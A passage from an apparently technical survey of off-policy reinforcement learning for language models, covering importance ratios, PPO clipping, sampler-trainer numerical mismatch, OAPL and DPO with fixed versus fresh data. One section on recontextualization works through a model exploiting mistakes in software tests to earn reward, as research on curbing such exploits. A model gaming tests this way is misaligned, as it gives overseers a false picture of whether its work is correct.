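Most implementations weight each token's contribution to the update by that token's own ratio rather than by the product. Suppose that in the two-token example the older model began with A half the time and the current model does so 80 per cent of the time.

| Response | Probability under the older model | Probability under the current model | First token's ratio | Second token's ratio | Whole-response ratio |
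|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right token | 0.45 | 0.784 | 1.6 | 1.09 | 1.74 |
| A, slip | 0.05 | 0.016 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 | none | 0.4 |

The second token's ratio correctly weights the right token relative to the slip. But only half the responses in the batch reach the prefix A, instead of 80 per cent, so what the model learns there gets too little weight. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the token ratio corrects the choice of the next token given the prefix but leaves the distribution of prefixes unchanged.

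Another error occurs at the first token, where the ratio of 1.6 corrects for how often A appears, but the rewards after A still include the older model's slips. A's estimated value therefore stays at 0.4, and the update lowers its probability. Like SARSA, the method includes the effects of later exploration, but that exploration comes from an outdated policy. The whole-response ratio corrects for this too, and gives A its current value of 0.88.

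The correction gives either a biased estimate or a noisy one. Li notes that the bias of token ratios can grow with the square of the response length, and recommends them only while the two policies are close.

### PPO's clipping and truncated ratios

PPO makes several updates on each batch and limits how far they can move each token's probability. Let $r$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the batch, and $A$ its advantage. With the usual limit of 0.2, PPO maximizes

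$$\min\big(r A,\; \text{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any value below 0.8 with 0.8 and any value above 1.2 with 1.2.

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 at the start and an advantage of +1. After one update its probability is 0.115, so $r = 1.15$ and the token still contributes to the next update. After another it is 0.13, so $r = 1.3$. The objective is now clipped at 1.2, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer contributes. If the advantage were −1 at this same ratio, the minimum would be −1.3, and the token would still contribute because the update would bring its probability back down.

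Clipping stops a token from pushing its own probability further, but doesn't reverse the change already made. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, point out that the first update on a batch is never clipped, since every ratio starts at 1. A large first update can therefore move the policy far in a single step.

The clip also depends on which probability goes in the denominator. Suppose the sampling software gave the token a probability of 0.10, the training software gives it 0.13 with the same weights, and updates have since raised it to 0.143. Its full importance ratio is

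$$\frac{0.143}{0.10} = \frac{0.143}{0.13} \times \frac{0.13}{0.10} = 1.1 \times 1.3 = 1.43.$$

If PPO divides by 0.13, the ratio of 1.1 leaves out the difference between the two programs. If it divides by 0.10, the ratio is already 1.3 before any update, so the token never contributes when its advantage is positive. *Decoupled PPO* clips only the factor of 1.1, which measures how far the updates have moved the policy, and uses the factor of 1.3 as a weight.

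*Truncated importance sampling* caps that weight, often at 2. If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the sampler gave it 0.01, the token gets a weight of 2 instead of 5. This keeps one rare token from dominating the update, but it leaves tokens underrepresented if the sampler produces them too rarely.

### Where the mismatch comes from

| Source | What differs | Usual treatment |
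|---|---|---|
| Several updates on one batch | The training program's weights before and after the updates | PPO's clipping |
| Delayed samples | The sampler's older weights and the current ones | Importance ratios, and a limit on the delay |
| Different software | Token probabilities computed from identical weights | Truncated importance sampling, or matching the calculations |

Delays come from *asynchronous training*, in which the sampler generates responses while another program updates the model. This keeps the training hardware from sitting idle until the longest response is finished. The sampler receives new weights at intervals, so its responses can come from weights that are one or many updates old.

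The software mismatch is harder to notice because it appears even when the sampler has the latest weights. Developers use one program, such as vLLM, to generate text quickly and another, such as FSDP, to compute gradients. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The two programs order their calculations differently, and the order can also change with the number of responses they process at once.

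### How large the software mismatch is

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the problem in Qwen2.5-32B. vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1, while FSDP gave the same tokens a probability of 0.

Such contradictions are rare. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) found a small average difference in Qwen3-1.7B, but the largest differences in a batch came close to 1 in log-probability, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In an example from Qwen3-8B, the sampler produced "The problem states that", but after "states", the training software assigned the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break.

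Lower-precision arithmetic speeds up sampling but widens the gap. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports an average difference per token of about 0.02 in log-probability, or 2 per cent in probability, with 8-bit sampling and less than 0.001 in log-probability with the usual 16-bit sampling. On long responses the 8-bit differences added up to 8.9, a factor of about 7,000 in the whole-response ratio.

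*Mixture-of-experts* models have more extreme errors. They send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts process it. Yu and colleagues found that most differences in such a model were still close to zero, but large ones were far more common than in an ordinary model.

They also show why the same numerical error matters more for some tokens than for others. If $p$ is the training software's probability for a token, and the two programs' log-odds for it differ by $d$, the importance ratio is

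$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{d}.$$

With $d = 1$, the ratio is 2.55 for a token with probability 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. A fixed limit of 2 would truncate the unlikely token's ratio but not the likely one's, although the underlying error is the same. Yu and colleagues propose *calibrated importance sampling*, which instead uses a limit of $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, or about 3.1 for the unlikely token and 1.02 for the likely one.

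### When the software mismatch destabilizes training

To test whether the mismatch alone can ruin a training run, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities exactly match the training software's. It uses the same model code and fixes the order of every addition. They then trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM.

The first experiment used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which rules out drift from repeated updates. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The run with vLLM improved for 280 steps and then deteriorated. Its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534. Training Qwen3-1.7B was also much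 more stable with VeXact.

The mismatch also caused failures when Qwen3-1.7B was trained using GRPO with four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. When GRPO used the training software's own probabilities in the denominator, the reward fell to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. Estimates of how far the policy had moved stayed almost flat during the first decline, so a developer watching them would have had no warning.

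Using the sampler's probabilities in the denominator prevented the final collapse, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4. Zhong and colleagues argue that an update improves the model as the training software computes it, but some of this improvement disappears when the sampling software runs the new weights. In a ten-step test, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the sign of their advantages, compared with none under VeXact.

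Truncated importance sampling came close to VeXact's results when combined with discarding whole responses on which the two programs disagreed too much. Discarding worked better when the criterion included only the difference between the programs than when it also included how far the policy had moved since sampling.

The effects are milder on smaller and shorter tasks. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on primary-school mathematics. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across five sets of mathematics problems and three runs.

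| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated token ratio | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Truncated whole-response ratio | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

No model collapsed when trained without a correction, and the best correction added between 1.3 and 3.8 points. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the differences between methods are about as large as the variation between runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B did not collapse here but failed in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, so the mismatch does not always make a given model fail. The different outcomes could be due to response length, since longer responses give errors more tokens over which to accumulate, or to training length, since a run that fails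 after step 280 would look healthy if it stopped at step 200.

A badly chosen limit can do more harm than the mismatch. On the smallest model, a fixed limit of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated method, but the average score fell to 8.9. Raising small weights towards 1 reduced the average score to 6.0, although weights below 1 contribute almost none of the noise.

Developers can also accept the mismatch to gain speed. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the conference version of the work by Yao, Liu and colleagues, found that with truncated importance sampling, a model trained on responses from an 8-bit sampler performed no worse than one trained on responses from a 16-bit sampler.

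### Samples from an older model

A software mismatch stays about the same size throughout training, whereas a mismatch caused by delay grows with every update. Li, Zhou and Lan compared the two in 40-step runs on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In the delayed runs, the sampler kept its initial weights throughout.

Sampling from an older or slightly different model produces the same error term as mismatched temperatures. This term pulls the model towards or away from the sampler's distribution. Marek and Ryabinin's *score centering* removes it by subtracting the average gradient that the sampler's distribution would give at each prefix.

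Score centering does not change how often each token appears in the data. In the two-token example, the older sampler slips 10 per cent of the time, so the centred update lowers the slip's score by 0.1 × 5.4 = 0.54 times the step size. If the current model slips only 2 per cent of the time, the score should fall by 0.02 × 5.88 = 0.12 times the step size. The update is more than four times as large as it should be, and the error grows as the model moves further from the sampler. An importance ratio shrinks the update as the slip becomes rarer.

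This explains why the best correction depends on the source of the mismatch. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are from single runs, and the others are averages over three runs.

| Method | 0.6B, 8-bit sampler | 0.6B, delayed | 1.7B, delayed | 8B, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 8.2 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| Fresh samples, matching precision | 46.5 | 46.5 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
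| No correction | 26.4 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.0 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 51.4 |
| Truncated token ratio | 43.2 | 20.9 | 0.5 | 51.0 |
| Truncated ratio with centering | 46.0 | 32.0 | not tested | 51.8 |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | not tested | 31.7 | 51.9 | 49.6 |

With the 8-bit sampler, score centering matched training on fresh 16-bit samples. With delayed samples, every method did worse than fresh sampling, and training without a correction left the model unable to solve the puzzles. PPO's performance also fell to zero when the 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on delayed samples. The denominator of PPO's probability ratio was the current model's probability before each batch, so the ratio did not account for the delay.

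The truncated ratio failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model because the updates moved that model away from the sampler too quickly. By step 11 the effective sample size of its token ratios was below half the batch, and from then on the run diverged from one trained on fresh samples. Li, Zhou and Lan propose the *discrepancy-lag correction*, which copies the current weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half the batch. It also clips the part of the ratio that comes from the delay and uses centering for the part that comes from software. Each run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model needed only one such copy in 40 steps.

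Without that copy, two of the three runs collapsed, even though their next-token probabilities still looked normal on the sampler's responses. The models had learned to write tokens that had a probability below 0.001 under the initial model. The old sampler almost never produced such tokens, so its responses covered them too poorly for any reweighting to correct the change.

Under more ordinary asynchronous training, with samples at most four updates old, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 55.9 per cent with the discrepancy-lag correction, 52.9 with the truncated ratio and 56.8 with fresh samples. Without a correction it still scored zero. These are single runs on a test of 64 puzzles, so gaps of a few points mean little. The discrepancy-lag correction took 80 seconds per step, compared with 44 for the truncated ratio and about 50 for training on fresh samples, so it cancelled the time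 that asynchronous training is meant to save. Some of the extra time may be avoidable, since the implementation ran a redundant calculation.

### Objectives designed for off-policy data

Ritter and colleagues reject the assumption that delayed samples need to be made to look on-policy. Their method, OAPL, uses the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sampler in place of the reference model. Rearranged, it gives a condition that the best policy must meet for every response:

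$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

OAPL estimates $V^*$ from a group of the sampler's responses and minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The expectation is over the sampler's responses, so OAPL needs no importance ratio.

If half of the sampler's answers to a question are right, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong and $\beta = 1$, then $V^*$ is 0.62. The log-ratio should be 0.38 for a right answer and −0.62 for a wrong one, so the target policy answers correctly 73 per cent of the time. Once the policy reaches that rate, the updates stop, however long the sampler keeps its old weights. An uncorrected policy gradient would continue in the same direction. To get beyond 73 per cent, OAPL has to copy the new policy to the sampler and begin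 another round.

For the mathematics experiments, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, and updated OAPL's sampler every 50 steps. They compared OAPL with GRPO, which used importance ratios and samples at most one step old. Over three runs, OAPL had higher average scores on all three sets of competition problems, both with one attempt per problem and with five or ten. The variety of responses collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. OAPL also remained stable when they updated the sampler every 100 steps.

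The programming experiment involved longer delays. Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 14-billion-parameter model on two fixed batches of responses, each for roughly 400 updates or more. On 279 programming problems, the resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other developers had trained from the same starting model with a variant of GRPO. The OAPL training used about 200,000 responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6 per cent and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured. They also reported the best of OAPL's four checkpoints.

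Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, go further and derive a GRPO-like update without assuming anything about who wrote the responses. They start from a KL penalty, with weight $\tau$, for leaving the current policy $\pi_k$. The best policy under that penalty must give the same value of

$$a_i = r_i - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_k(y_i \mid x)}$$

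for every response $y_i$ to a prompt. A natural loss is therefore the sum of $(a_i - a_j)^2$ over all pairs. At the start of the update $\pi = \pi_k$, so the logarithms are zero and $a_i - a_j$ equals the difference in rewards. One gradient step then changes the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. This is REINFORCE with a group baseline, or GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

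The derivation shows that the update makes sense for responses from any source, but not that repeating it leads to the best policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues warn of this, using a problem with three actions. Suppose the actions earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed sampler picks them 30, 60 and 10 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.58, so each update changes the actions' scores in proportion to −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second action gains most at every step, and the policy ends up always choosing it, although the third earns more. An importance ratio would correct these proportions.

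They conclude that GRPO's clipping matters much more than its importance ratios, and that the usual clipping range is often narrower than necessary. The delayed Countdown runs only partly support this. In those runs, clipping helped when the ratio was relative to the sampler's weights, but PPO's clipping relative to a more recent policy did not prevent collapse.

The two bodies of evidence agree more than their conclusions suggest. The methods that succeed with long delays all use the sampler's probabilities to keep the policy close to the one that generated the data, and they update the sampler before the policy moves too far from it. OAPL uses a KL penalty and updates the sampler on a fixed schedule, while the discrepancy-lag correction uses clipping and updates the sampler at a measured threshold. Neither group's results support using an ordinary policy gradient on old samples without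 limiting how far the policy moves from the sampler.

The number of updates is also a poor measure of delay. Li, Zhou and Lan found that how far the model moved depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Their learning rate was high, and a truncated ratio failed after 11 steps. Ritter and colleagues used a different optimizer in their mathematics runs, with a very low learning rate and tight limits on each gradient, so 50 of their updates may have moved the model less than those 11 steps did. Measuring the divergence between the sampler and the current policy would make the experiments easier to compare.

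The OAPL results also do not show that delay is harmless, because Ritter and colleagues changed the training objective and the delay together and did not test OAPL with fresh samples. On Countdown, where a comparison with fresh samples exists, they scored higher than delayed samples at every delay tested.

### Sampling under one instruction and training under another

In *recontextualization*, developers deliberately create a mismatch by sampling a response under one instruction and training on it as if the model had written it for the same task under a different instruction. For example, the sampling prompt might forbid exploiting mistakes in a set of software tests, while the training prompt allows it. Correcting for this mismatch with an importance ratio would defeat the purpose, because the average update would then be the same as in ordinary training with the permissive prompt.

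Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 and an honest solution earns 0.6, and the model uses the exploit half the time when the prompt allows it but only 5 per cent of the time when the prompt forbids it. Suppose also that each kind of response has its own score and the baseline is the average reward. Ordinary training with the permissive prompt then raises the exploit's score by 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 times the step size. With recontextualization, the increase is 0.05 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.019 times the step size. The exploit's score still rises, but about a fifth as fast, because the exploit is rare in the data. This slowdown lasts only as long as the model keeps obeying the stricter prompt.

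## What DPO learns from fixed data, and how online training compares

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. In its standard form, DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs without sampling any responses. Like OAPL, it starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

### From the best policy to a loss on pairs

When a whole response counts as one action, the formula is

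$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, give the remaining steps. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels from that difference. DPO therefore puts the log-ratios into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$:

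$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward*, and $m$ is the preferred response's lead in implicit reward. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l)\right],$$

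where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and the dispreferred response. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred response's lead $m$ grows, so pairs the policy already separates well have little further effect.

For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. It does not depend on what the policy would write now, so the loss does not change if training has led the policy to answer a prompt with a response that is not in the comparison data.

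In theory this does no harm. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the data include every possible response often enough, $\pi^*$ minimizes the loss whoever wrote the pairs. DPO needs no importance ratio for the same reason that tabular Q-learning needs none, which is that the sampling policy does not affect the solution as long as it covers every possibility. In practice, no preference data set comes close to covering every possible response.

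When each pair has only one label, as in most real data, DPO's loss keeps falling as $m$ grows and never reaches a minimum. *IPO* (identity preference optimization) replaces the loss with $(m - \tfrac12)^2$, which is lowest when the gap between the two log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the gap is larger than that, IPO trains the model to shrink it.

### How a preferred response becomes less likely

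Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so $m = 0$ and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −55 and −65. The log-ratios are then −5 and −13, so $m = 0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$ and the loss falls to 0.371, even though the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely than at the start.

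The loss cannot distinguish this outcome from others with the same gap.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Gap between log-ratios | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 (start) | −52 (start) | 0 | 0.693 |
| −46 | −56 | 8 | 0.371 |
| −50 | −60 | 8 | 0.371 |
| −55 | −65 | 8 | 0.371 |

Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the two responses lose goes to responses that nobody compared. A log-probability of −50 is a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so the pair itself frees almost no probability. But the model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so an update that makes these two less likely also makes many similar ones less likely.

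Because a model's responses share parameters, an update on one pair can make the preferred response less likely, which could not happen if each response had its own separate score. Suppose a model has a single adjustable setting, which controls how strongly it favors formal wording, and three possible responses, each with probability one third. The dispreferred response has a formality of 1, the preferred response 2, and a third response, which no judge has seen, 4. Only raising the setting can widen the preferred response's lead over the dispreferred one. Raising it by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.14 for the dispreferred response, 0.23 for the preferred one and 0.63 for the third. The preferred response is now further ahead of the dispreferred one but has lost about a third of its own probability, and the model usually writes the third response. This is an improvement only if the judges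 would have liked even more formal wording.

A simple identity limits how far preferred responses can rise when both responses in each pair come from the reference model. The average change in log-probability over the reference model's responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

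which is never positive. The average change for preferred responses plus the average change for dispreferred ones is twice this amount. Preferred responses can therefore rise only if the dispreferred ones fall by more. As Tajwar and colleagues report, *From r to Q* proved a related result: if the reference model exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses, their implicit rewards must fall on average.

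The identity applies to averages over everything the reference model might write, so a model can still memorize a few training examples. In a small artificial problem, Tajwar and colleagues found that IPO made preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely when the data set was small for the model's capacity. With more prompts, both became less likely, and other responses became more likely.

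Tajwar and colleagues saw both outcomes in language models too. With Pythia-1.4B, a small model, DPO lowered the probability of both responses. With Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback data, it raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other. The responses in UltraFeedback come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the researchers suggest that DPO can move the probabilities of such distinct responses in opposite directions if the model is large enough. Training a model to imitate only the preferred responses raised the probability of the rejected ones as well.

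*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that when models were first fine-tuned on human responses, DPO moved their output away from human responses in all four settings tested, even though people had written both responses in every pair. Without the fine-tuning, the same DPO training moved the output closer to human responses in three of the four settings. A model that already imitates its data well has little room to move closer to it, so further training tends to move it away. The measure is similarity to human writing, so a drop could accompany better or worse answers.

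### DPO token by token

The formula for $V^*_\beta$, the value of a prefix under the best KL-penalized policy, explains the claim in *From r to Q* that DPO learns token values. At each prefix $s$, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = V^*_\beta(s,a) - V^*_\beta(s).$$

The left side, a single token's implicit reward, is therefore that token's advantage. Summing these advantages over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $r(x,y) - V^*_\beta(x)$, which is the whole response's implicit reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

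In the two-token example with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that starts with A or B equally often, the best policy has the following implicit rewards.

| Response | First token | Second token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right token | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| A, slip | +0.09 | −5.89 | −5.80 |
| B | −0.10 | none | −0.10 |

Almost all of the penalty for a slip goes to the slip itself, and A keeps a positive value, even though its average reward under the reference model is only 0.4, compared with 0.7 for B. These are the kind of values Q-learning learns, unlike PPO's.

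Judges compare only whole responses, so the data don't directly measure the value of single tokens. The division of credit among tokens comes from the model itself, because its next-token probabilities must sum to 1 at every prefix. With enough data, only one policy meets that requirement and matches all the comparisons. But many policies can fit limited data equally well, and their token values can differ widely.

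### What changes when the pairs are fresh

Guo, Zhang and colleagues established an early approach to online training with a DPO-style loss in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes a current version, in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt and a second language model judges pairs of them. The loss and the fixed reference model are the same as before.

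Fresh pairs give the update a different meaning. If both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of the log-probability over all of them is zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right].$$

On average, raising the winners' probability changes the model in the same way as lowering the losers'. At the first update, all pairs have equal weight, so online DPO is REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for winning a comparison and −1 for losing it. Later updates weight the pairs unequally, so the two no longer match exactly. According to a summary in *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) goes further and shows theoretically that online DPO reduces to supervised training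 on the preferred responses.

A reward of +1 or −1 doesn't reflect how much better one response is than the other. If judges in the two-token example follow the Bradley-Terry model, a successful A response beats B 57 per cent of the time and a slip beats it 0.3 per cent of the time, so responses beginning with A win 51.7 per cent of their comparisons with B. The first update therefore makes A slightly more likely. A policy gradient on the rewards themselves makes A less likely, because it uses the full −5 for a slip.

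Fixed pairs from the reference model produce the same first update as fresh pairs, because the policy and the reference model are identical at that point. Later updates differ because fresh pairs contain slips at the policy's current rate, while fixed pairs contain one slip in every ten A responses, however rare slips have become. If the policy begins to write something new, fresh pairs will include it and a judge will assess it.

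### The same loss with fixed and fresh pairs

The main experiment on this difference, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), trained policies with the IPO loss and changed only the source of the pairs. It used four public data sets: summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers.

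To simulate a human judge, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on each data set and used it to relabel all the pairs. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, learned from the same pairs and then labelled the responses that the policy wrote during training. The online policies therefore had no extra information about the judge's preferences. Both kinds of policy started from a model trained to imitate all the responses in the data.

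The large judge then compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy. Longer training moves a policy further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from that point. They tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, which should have favoured the offline results.

On all four data sets, performance rose and then fell as the divergence grew, because both kinds of training eventually exploited errors in what they had learned about the judge. Online training generally performed better at the same divergence. Its peak was also higher on every data set, by a large margin for summaries and helpful answers and a smaller one for the other two.

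### Testing explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it uses more varied responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, the pairs reproduced the online run, as expected, because the same starting point and the same data give the same updates. In random order, they improved offline training very little, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the results came close to online training. The shuffled run had the same responses and labels as the online run, but many of its early pairs came from late policies and contained responses that the new policy would hardly ever have written itself at that stage.

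Lightly shuffling the order did not affect performance, which declined only when the shuffling was extensive. This agrees with the finding from asynchronous training that samples a few updates old do little harm if the method controls for them.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training did worse because the responses in the fixed data were too poor. They replaced those responses with pairs from the fully trained online policy, which won most of its comparisons, and had the large judge label the pairs. Offline training on these better responses barely improved on the starting model. In theory it should have worked, since the best policy for the IPO loss maximizes its win rate against the source of the data, minus the KL penalty. But that result assumes the source could have produced any response, and in practice the trained policy produced a narrow range.

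Further tests varied which policies wrote the two responses. "Early" here means an online policy after 800 updates, and "late" means one after 4,000.

| Source of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original data, similar to two responses from the starting model | Among the best |
| Starting model and early policy | Among the best |
| Early policy and late policy | Worse |
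| Late policy for both | Barely better than the starting model |

Training worked better when at least one of the two responses was of a kind the starting model would write. Such responses are on-policy when training begins, which is also when an offline policy has the most to learn from them. A larger difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

The offline policies did learn to rank responses, as the loss trains them to do. Their implicit rewards matched the judge's choice in 60 to 70 per cent of the original pairs, compared with below 50 per cent for the online policies. The online policies still wrote better answers, and among offline runs, ranking accuracy had almost no relation to the quality of the writing. None of the policies could rank its own responses significantly better than chance. The probability of the preferred responses in the original data fell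 in every type of run, and it fell most in offline runs. This is less of a concern for online policies, because they can move towards better responses that are not in the data.

Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only imitates the better response of each pair. Online training still did better overall, so the gap was not due solely to comparing two responses, but on the Chatbot Arena data the offline version was equal or slightly ahead. With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so variety was a better explanation here than it was for IPO. Imitation can use a good response from any source, whereas a contrastive loss can be reduced by pushing apart the probabilities of two unfamiliar responses, both so unlikely that the model's writing hardly changes.

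Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters showed the same pattern, though the gap narrowed slowly with size. On two of the three data sets in this test, the results with shuffled online data approached those of online training much faster as model size increased. For larger models, having the right responses may therefore matter more and their order less, but in practice obtaining those responses requires running the online training first.

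The design is strong evidence that fresh sampling caused the gap in these experiments. However, the models are small and old, and the judge was a model whose preferences a smaller model of the same family could learn fairly well, so the gaps may differ in size with current models or human judges.

### When fixed data are enough

Tajwar and colleagues separated two features that many online methods combine: sampling from the current policy and lowering the probability of some responses. They call the second a *negative gradient*. PPO uses both, DPO on fixed data uses only the negative gradient, and repeatedly imitating the best of the policy's own samples uses only sampling from the current policy.

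Their clearest tests rewarded responses for length, so the true reward was known, but the policies still learned from preference data. They varied how fresh the samples were by changing how many responses the policy wrote before learning from them, while keeping each update's batch size the same.

| Task | Responses with the highest reward | Effect of fresher samples | DPO compared with imitating preferred responses |
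|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest response | Rare under the reference model | Faster and better learning | Much better |
| Length close to the average of 203 | Common under the reference model | Little difference | Similar |
| Shortest response, with preference data made up mostly of very short responses | Rare under the reference model | Larger benefit than in the first task | Much better |

Offline training is therefore sufficient when the reference model already gives good responses a high probability, because the policy needs to change little and old samples still resemble its outputs. When good responses are rare, the policy must change more, and fresh samples continue to reflect its outputs as it does. Tajwar and colleagues note that real preference labels tend to favour longer responses than people usually write, so good responses are probably rare under the reference model in most real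 training. In their experiments with Pythia-1.4B on a simulated preference task, fresher samples led to higher rewards with both REINFORCE and a method that imitates the policy's own samples in proportion to their reward.

Reusing each sample for several updates did less harm than using old samples once. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because its clipping discards samples once the policy has moved too far. Imitating the best samples worked better with two updates than with one, but many more updates kept the policy close to its older behaviour.

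The two features also worked well together. In the two tasks that reward the shortest response, DPO on fresh pairs learned faster and got better final results than DPO on fixed pairs, PPO or imitation. In the average-length task, all of them did about equally well.

Tajwar and colleagues explain both benefits by a difference between two ways of matching a target distribution. The KL-penalized objective equals a constant minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so on-policy reinforcement learning minimizes this divergence, called the *reverse* one. Supervised training on reward-weighted responses minimizes the *forward* divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$. If every response has its own score, one gradient step changes the score of response $y$ in proportion to

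$$\text{reverse:}\quad \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right], \qquad \text{forward:}\quad \pi^*(y) - \pi(y).$$

Suppose there are two equally good responses, one of which the policy already writes more often, and one poor response.

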